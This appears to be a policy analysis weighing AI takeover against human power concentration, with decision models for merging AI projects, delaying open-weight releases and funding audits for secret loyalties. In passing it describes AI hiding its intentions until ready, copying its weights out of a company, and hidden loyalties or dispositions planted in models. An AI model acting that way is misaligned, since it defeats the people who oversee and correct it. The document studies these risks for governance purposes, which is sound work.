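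Another commenter noticed that work on alignment changes the outcome only when developers barely succeed or barely fail. The takeovers it prevents may therefore be milder than average, because an AI that developers nearly managed to align may have kept some human values. The legislator should likewise compare the takeovers that a merger would prevent with the dictatorships it would cause. If mergers mainly prevent the milder kind of takeover, the right $w$ is lower than it would be for an average takeover.

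### Whether permanent rule by a few could be acceptable

80,000 Hours considers three reasons a future with concentrated power might be all right. AI could produce so much wealth that a ruler might let everyone live better than today's richest people. A secure ruler would have no practical reason to censor or torture anyone. And the people in power might want to improve the world, perhaps having taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race. 80,000 Hours finds none of these very convincing. It cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, as an example of what a few people with unchecked power can do.

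Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) goes much further. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one person with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. He argues that rulers have behaved badly mostly because they faced rivals, needed their subjects' labour or received false information. In the Soviet Union, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and met his target by slaughtering the herds needed for later years. A secure ruler with an honest AI adviser would have none of these problems. Herd expects decades or centuries of reflection to make such a ruler kinder, because most people feel some goodwill towards others and the ruler could be generous while giving up very little.

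One reader objected that wanting profit or pleasure is no excuse for hurting people to get it. By that standard, someone who harmed others for a small gain was already a bad person, and as an absolute ruler would have plenty of small gains to pursue. A commenter in *Alignment to evil* argued that power has usually made people more sadistic, and that those who expect power to enlighten a ruler are imagining themselves as the ruler.

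Herd debated the question with the LessWrong user cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*. One reader doubted that comfort produces moral progress, arguing that progress often comes from hardship and discontent. The reader imagined a three-year-old with an AI that granted every wish, who could ask for help growing up but might never think to. An AI adviser could also steer a ruler towards whatever ideology its developers had favoured. Another reader observed that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd conceded this, but thought the easiest way to be admired would be to make people's lives better.

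No one has ever held the kind of power Herd describes, so we can't test his forecast directly against history. He calls his estimates very uncertain and would prefer a slowdown or pause. Although he is one of the most optimistic writers on concentrated rule, his choice between concentrating advanced AI and letting it spread depends partly on alignment. He says he would be undecided if serious misalignment weren't a concern.

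Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* is much more pessimistic about a single ruler, even without assuming that the ruler is cruel. In its simplest model, one person in 10,000 would use distant galaxies for what is truly best, and one in 10,000 wants the same galaxies for something worthless. Everyone else cares mainly about places nearer home. With one ruler, the chance that the galaxies are used well is one in 10,000. With 100 people sharing power, the expected share of the possible value is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 43%, close to the maximum of 50%. If some people would destroy everything and could do so alone, increasing the number of powerholders beyond about 10,000 starts to do harm.

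Forethought warns that the results are very sensitive to its guesses. The model also depends on there being a correct morality by which twice the resources can produce twice the good. Someone who accepts both the guesses and this assumption should think a typical dictator would waste almost as much of the future as an AI with worthless goals, so their $w$ would be close to 1 and they would vote against merging in the first case. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could think a prosperous dictatorship far better than extinction, and vote for merging.

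### What no forecast can settle

The weight $w$ combines a prediction about what each ruler would do with a judgement about how bad that would be. Evidence about dictators' psychology or AI systems' goals can improve the prediction, but we would still have to make the judgement even if every prediction were perfect.

Suppose two legislators agree that a permanent dictator has a 95% chance of being benign, which would lose a tenth of the value of a free future, and a 5% chance of practising cruelty on a huge scale. They also agree that AI takeover would mean extinction, which would lose all of that value. One thinks the cruelty would be ten times as bad as extinction, so dictatorship loses 0.6 on average and takeover loses 1. That makes $w$ about 1.7, and merging is worthwhile in the first case. The other thinks the cruelty would be twenty times as bad, so dictatorship loses 1.1, $w$ is about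 0.9, and merging does more harm than good. Forecasting can't resolve this disagreement, because they differ only on how bad the cruelty would be.

Argument might change how people weigh human dictatorship against AI takeover. Someone who says dictatorship is ten times as bad as takeover should be willing to accept almost 10 extra percentage points of takeover risk to avoid 1 percentage point of dictatorship risk. If they find that trade absurd, they have a reason to lower the tenfold figure.

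Argument can also show which values matter to the comparison. Some philosophers hold that political power is valuable in itself, but almost everyone would lose it in either disaster, so this view gives little reason to think one is worse than the other. Opinions about AI rule affect the comparison more. In a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments, and that this would be much better than keeping human control. The post describes a deliberate choice, not a takeover, but a reader convinced by it would no longer count the loss of human control as a disaster in itself and would judge AI rule only by the AI's values.

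A poll could measure how voters weigh AI takeover against human power concentration. A legislator might feel bound to follow the result, but whether they should is a separate moral question.

### Choosing without agreeing on the weight

An analyst who can't justify a value for $w$ can still report the break-even weight and let each reader compare it with their own. Suppose the members of a committee have weights between 0.5 and 4. If merging cuts the takeover risk from 8% to 6%, the break-even weight is 1.5 and they disagree about whether to merge. If it cuts the risk from 30% to 20%, the break-even weight is 0.3 and they all favour merging. They could therefore study alignment before debating the moral question, since evidence for the second case would end their disagreement.

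When someone is unsure which weight to use and averages over several, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that takeover is three times as bad as dictatorship and that dictatorship is three times as bad as takeover. If dictatorship counts as 1, takeover counts as 3 or one-third, which averages about 1.7. That is above 1.5, so the legislator should merge in the first case. If takeover counts as 1 instead, dictatorship averages about 1.7, and the 3 extra points of dictatorship risk far outweigh the 2-point reduction in takeover risk, so the same beliefs now lead to the opposite advice. Anyone who averages should therefore explain why one disaster is a better unit than the other, or show that the advice holds for both.

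A better policy can also make the disagreement irrelevant to the decision. If stronger checks limited the added dictatorship risk to 0.5 points instead of 3, the break-even weight in the first case would fall from 1.5 to 0.25, and everyone on the committee would support merging. Research on whether inspectors can restrain a centralized project could therefore settle the vote even if members' values stayed the same.

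### Actions that reduce both risks

An action that makes both disasters less likely is worthwhile for any positive $w$, provided it doesn't take too many resources. 80,000 Hours gives the example of alignment audits, which make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with an AI's goals. Better security for model weights can also reduce both risks by making the weights harder for would-be dictators to steal and for an AI to copy out of the company.

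Not all alignment research belongs in this group. Teaching AI systems to obey orders more reliably should make AI takeover less likely, but it would also give a dictator a more dependable workforce. An audit that looks for any hidden goal, whoever or whatever put it there, avoids this problem.

The moral weight can still matter when there isn't enough money for every good action. Suppose one programme cuts the takeover risk by 1 percentage point and the dictatorship risk by half a point, while another at the same price cuts the takeover risk by half a point and the dictatorship risk by 1 point. Either is better than doing nothing, but a funder who can afford only one should choose the one that does more to prevent the worse disaster.

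## Acting now, waiting, and actions that help either way

A funder who can afford only one of two programmes this year may be able to afford the other next year, and by then someone may have answered the question that the choice depends on. Legislators and AI developers can often wait too. Waiting is most valuable when one option is irreversible, because anyone who takes that option can't change course in response to what they learn afterwards.

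### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked this out for decisions about whether to preserve or develop wild land, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. An authority that keeps the forest this year can choose again next year, when it knows more about what the forest is worth, but it loses that choice if it builds the road now.

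Analysts usually ignored this difference. They replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and picked the option with the best total, so they recommended building too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, conceded that this may seem irrational but said that generations of analysts, including himself, had done it. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Even someone who cares only about average results should count it.

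In a hypothetical example, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 70% chance that publishing would help defenders more than attackers, which scores 6 points, and a 30% chance that it would help attackers more, which scores −10. Keeping the weights closed scores 0. Publishing now scores 1.2 on average (70% of 6, minus 30% of 10), so a developer who had to make a final choice now should publish.

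Now suppose the developer can wait a year and will then know who benefits more. The delay lowers the score in the good case by 1 point, because defenders go without the model for a year. The developer then has a 70% chance of publishing and gaining 5 points, and a 30% chance of keeping the weights closed and scoring 0. That averages 3.5 points, almost three times as much as publishing now.

Write $p$ for the chance that defenders benefit more and $c$ for the cost of waiting in that case. Waiting is better than publishing now if

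$$10(1-p) > pc.$$

The left side is the average loss that the answer would prevent, and the right side is the average loss from the delay. When $p$ is 70%, the answer prevents an average loss of 3 points, so waiting is better only if the loss from delay in the good case is below about 4.3 points. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the same rule for business investment.

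A developer that can wait also needs more confidence to publish immediately. If it could only publish now or not at all, it should publish when $p$ is above 62.5%. If it can wait a year and lose 1 point by doing so, it should publish now only when $p$ is above 91%.

The benefit of waiting depends on learning something during the year. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, which uses an older name for the same idea, notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A developer who waited and learned nothing would publish a year late and score 0.5 points on average. Waiting is therefore better than publishing now only if the chance of getting the answer within the year exceeds about 23%.

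Economists measure option value in more than one way. Fisher compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing, which gives 3 points here. The OECD compares waiting and learning with the best choice available today, which gives 2.3 points. The second figure is more useful to this developer because it is how much they would lose by publishing today.

The OECD found few estimates of how large option value is. One study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of another year's learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. The Costa Rican result is a reason not to put much effort into perfecting the timing of a release while the 6 and the 10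 are still guesses.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example, governments that wait for better climate science avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. If a developer delays publishing its weights, a rival might pull so far ahead that open weights could no longer keep it in check. Suppose this is the only downside of waiting, and that publishing would achieve nothing once the rival was that far ahead. Publishing now would then be better only if the rival had more than a 71% chance of pulling that far ahead within the year.

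These results are for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of them change when people can develop land a little at a time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. AI developers have intermediate options, such as giving the weights to vetted researchers first and to the public later, which lets them learn from real use before giving up control.

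### Permanent releases under a temporary policy

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Hosting sites can take the weights down, but people who already have copies can share them in other ways. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes how Mistral AI released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

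However, a government can end a policy of permitting releases. Suppose a country's developers publish a new model every six months, and the government ends the policy after two years. Four models remain in circulation, but the developers never publish the fifth, which would probably have been the most capable. The risk of a permissive policy therefore depends on how much harm the models published before it ends can do.

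Permission can become harder to withdraw as more businesses rely on open models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese open ones, according to the congressional report that Uren discusses. According to the same report, figures from routing services may greatly understate companies' use of Chinese models because they miss companies that run the models on their own computers. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration has considered disclosure rules partly because new restrictions could anger industry or Beijing.

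Merging AI projects is also hard to reverse. A government with several projects can merge them next year, but a powerful centralized project might resist being split up. For the legislator who gives workable checks a 60% chance, merging now would gain 1.4 points on average, since it gains 5 if the checks work and loses 4 if they don't. But waiting to learn whether the checks work is better as long as the delay loses less than about 2.7 points if they do. Someone who favours merging could therefore have a good reason to vote against it this year.

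### Waiting for a first serious incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people worried about AI should not use their political capital to ban open weights in advance. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one begins. He therefore concludes that advocates should push for early action only against dangers where acting after the first small incident would be too late.

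Alexander thinks we need to act on AI takeover before the danger is visible, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, and alignment research could take years. He thinks crime with open models leaves time to respond. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but the government would act long before the internet collapsed. He also values open weights because they could give users AI that belongs to them and doesn't depend on a company's rules.

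Bioterrorism is the hardest case for his argument. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a campaign that would have killed one person might kill two, and governments would then ban open weights. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between those two points. But he thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get the government's attention.

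Whether Alexander's policy is better than restricting releases now depends on the chance of a warning. Suppose leaving releases legal gains 3 points before counting any attack. A small attack that comes first loses 1 point, and a ban then prevents anything worse. A mass attack without warning loses 11 points. If one or the other is certain to happen, Alexander's policy is better when the chance of a warning is above 80%. If the chance of any attack is only 50%, the threshold falls to a 50% chance that an attack, if it happens, is the small one.

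Suppose bioterrorists make an attempt once every two years on average, at random times, and the stage between slightly and extremely dangerous AI lasts one year. The chance of at least one attempt during that year is about 39%. If AI made attempts four times as frequent, the chance would be about 86%. The crux is therefore how many attempts to expect during that stage, which depends on both how fast AI improves and how many people want to carry out attacks.

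An attempted attack might not be a useful warning, though. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody, which Alexander finds reassuring, but an attack twice as effective would still cause no deaths to alarm anyone. A small first attack could also mislead people about how dangerous the model is. Nobody can withdraw the model used in that attack, which matters little if the model is only slightly dangerous. But the attack might be small because the attacker was incompetent, and a better attacker could use the same model to kill thousands.

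Events in 2026 give mixed evidence for Alexander's political theory. The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed the Hugging Face break-in within three months, as he might have predicted. But the autumn attack on South Korean banks, reportedly carried out with a tool running on a Chinese open model, led to no general American limit on open weights. The attack may have been too far away, or the model's role too unclear, to cause a panic. If so, it may take a worse incident than the one Alexander has in mind to get his policy adopted.

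### Monitoring before restricting

A government can act on test results instead of waiting for an attack. NTIA recommended this in July 2024, when it concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and keep the option to restrict later models. For each risk, officials would choose early indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

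Much of the early warning would come from closed models. NTIA proposed tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open model gaining it. It said restrictions work best before any open model has the capability. Alexander puts the gap at about six months, close to the estimates from Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute. If passing a law takes a year, legislators would need to pass it before a closed model gains the capability and have it take effect when one does.

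NTIA also argued that a ban would stop researchers and regulators from learning about open models. This complicates the comparison with the forest, where the cautious option still lets people study the trees. If most of the evidence about attack and defence comes from people using published weights, keeping the weights closed could put the developer's chance of getting an answer below the 23% needed to make waiting worthwhile. Staged access would reduce this problem if the vetted group included people who defend hospitals and banks.

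NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in its plan: the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

Two years later, both concerns still apply. The White House's voluntary reviews cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The government might review American open models later if their capabilities advance sharply.

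Testing closed models could provide the early warning NTIA wanted, if officials compared the results with a threshold and had the power to act on them. But a review of an open model after a breakthrough could come too late, because people might already have copied the weights. The US also can't stop foreign releases. NTIA's report covered models that could automatically find and exploit software flaws, and a Chinese developer has since released GLM-5.3, which can build an exploit without human help. The US can still restrict future American models, but it can no longer keep that capability out of open models.

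### Which answers can arrive in time

Waiting for an answer makes sense only if the answer can arrive before the decision. The main cruxes differ a lot in this respect.

| Crux | How people could answer it | Could the answer arrive before the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Can auditors find a secret loyalty? | Plant one in a test model and see whether they find it | Yes |
| Can several companies resist theft? | Hire a team with a state's resources to attack them | Yes |
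| Do defenders repair flaws before open models catch up? | Measure how long repairs take | Yes |
| Would checks on a centralized project hold? | Run exercises and try similar checks on existing companies | Partly |
| Can regulation restrain a race? | Pass a waiting period and see whether companies obey it | Yes, if legislators act early |
| Will one developer gain a lasting lead? | Watch the gaps between companies as AI does more research | Perhaps too late |
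| Would China speed up after a merger? | Merge the US projects and see | No |
| Do small attacks come before large ones? | Wait for an attack | No |

Tests are the easiest to arrange, though success in a test doesn't guarantee success against a real opponent. Auditors who find every hidden loyalty their colleagues plant may still miss one planted by a company with better AI systems. A failure is often more informative, because if auditors couldn't find even a crude hidden loyalty, legislators would know not to rely on them.

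Trials of institutions take longer and depend on people behaving normally while being watched. The White House accord is one such trial, from which the public could learn whether auditors get the access they need and whether companies fix what the auditors find. If auditors can't restrain companies that volunteered, they probably couldn't restrain a centralized project determined to evade them. Success with the volunteers would be weaker evidence that auditors could restrain such a project.

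No test can show how China would respond to a merger, and China's leaders may not know themselves. Analysts can study its reactions to smaller moves, such as the new limits on renting advanced chips, but a merger would be a far bigger provocation. Waiting doesn't help much if the only way to learn China's response is to go through with the merger. The government could make the merger easier to stop, for example by pooling safety research first and continuing only if China didn't speed up. But China might respond to the first step as if it were the whole merger.

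It is even harder to learn safely whether warnings will come before a disaster. Years without attacks provide little evidence. Suppose someone thinks the first serious attack is equally likely to be small or enormous. If a year without attacks is just as likely in either case, it should not change their view. Policymakers can study how often people attempt attacks and how quickly models improve, but they have to choose between Alexander's approach and earlier restrictions before this question is settled.

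### Actions that help either way

A robust action does more good than harm however the disputed questions turn out, so people can take it before those questions are settled. Forethought, for example, expects reliable processes to prevent AI systems from having secret loyalties, and research into better security, to help whether there is one AI project or several. 80,000 Hours also recommends requiring companies to disclose what their AI systems can do and how people are using them, and strengthening whistleblower protections.

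Secret loyalties and theft are dangerous whether there is one centralized project or several competing ones. Transparency could also help resolve some of the cruxes. For example, if companies had to report the capabilities of models they used only internally, legislators would have much better evidence of how far ahead the leader is.

Robust actions can also change the value of answering a question. In the original example, where checks had a 30% chance of being workable, answering question B was worth 1.5 points.

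Suppose an action makes only the several-projects option 2 points safer, for instance by helping competing companies share security tools. The centralized project would then be only 3 points safer than several projects if the checks work, instead of 5, and 6 points less safe if they don't, instead of 4. With an answer, the legislator would still merge the projects 30% of the time, but merging would gain only 3 points, so the answer would be worth 0.9 points. Without an answer, the legislator would need the chance of workable checks to exceed 67% to justify merging, up from 44%. A study costing the equivalent of 1 point would have been worthwhile before the action but not after it, even if it gave a certain answer.

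Now suppose an action makes both options 2 points safer, as a good test for secret loyalties might. The difference between the options stays the same, so the answer to question B is still worth 1.5 points. The legislator should take this action if it costs less than the equivalent of 2 points, because it saves 2 points whatever the answer is. The action and the research don't compete unless they need the same money or people.

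An action that makes the centralized project 2 points safer, without making several projects any safer, would lead the legislator to switch to merging. The centralized project would then be 7 points safer than several projects if the checks work and 2 points less safe if they don't, which makes merging 0.7 points better on average. Someone who trains inspectors for a centralized project may therefore make a merger more likely, even if they think of their work as neutral preparation.

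### How robust these actions are

Hadshar now has doubts about one of the standard examples, audits for secret loyalties. In her December 2025 interview with Qureshi, she said that these audits could weaken companies as a check on the government. A well-meaning company might give its models a hidden disposition that let it shut them down if officials used them to seize power. An audit would find and remove that protection. Whether audits do more good than harm could then depend on whether companies or officials are more dangerous, which also decides the case for executive oversight.

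In the earlier invented example, independent auditors reduced the risk from companies by 30% and the risk from officials by 10%. If audits instead raised the risk from officials by 10%, total risk would still fall from 6% to 5% when companies were twice as dangerous as officials, and to 5.8% when officials were twice as dangerous as companies. If the increase were 20%, total risk in the second case would rise to 6.2%, so audits would no longer help in both cases.

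Hadshar's worry is a better argument for replacing the hidden protection than for giving up audits. A company could publish a rule that its models must refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and let auditors check that the models follow it. Officials would know about the rule, so they could try to ban it or buy from another company. But the public wouldn't have to trust the company's leaders with a hidden means of control that they could use for their own coup.

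Other proposals have similar problems. Hadshar points out that tools for helping citizens coordinate could also help people planning a coup. She currently thinks the most robust work is helping society understand what is happening, for example through public fact-checking and forecasting tools. Transparency can also do harm if a report shows a competitor exactly how far behind it is. A legislator could reduce that danger by requiring companies to describe capabilities only broadly in public and give the details only to several independent bodies.

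80,000 Hours acknowledges that not everyone working on the problem would support everything on its list. One disputed idea might be building data centres in democracies outside the US. This would stop one government from controlling all the computing power, but it could give thieves more sites to attack. It is also more expensive and harder to reverse than an audit, so a funder would have more reason to wait for evidence.

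Surveys could help identify actions that people support for different reasons. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes a survey that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022. It went to 229 people thought to be knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and described their main plan for getting through the development of advanced AI safely. Comparing these answers could show whether a goal appeals to people with different plans or only to those who share one.

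Rethink Priorities shared the survey results separately, under a policy on how readers could pass them on. People first had to request access, but in July 2023 Rethink Priorities opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits of sharing had changed. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, its staff noted that the survey predated ChatGPT and that its omissions might now seem odd. An updated survey could ask respondents whether they would still support each goal if they changed their minds about alignment or about who is most likely to seize power.

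In another survey, published as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should have independent outsiders audit their models. But people who support audits may still disagree about who should do them. Those who fear company heads might want government auditors, while those who fear officials might prefer private ones. A legislator who wants audits to help in either case could require both.
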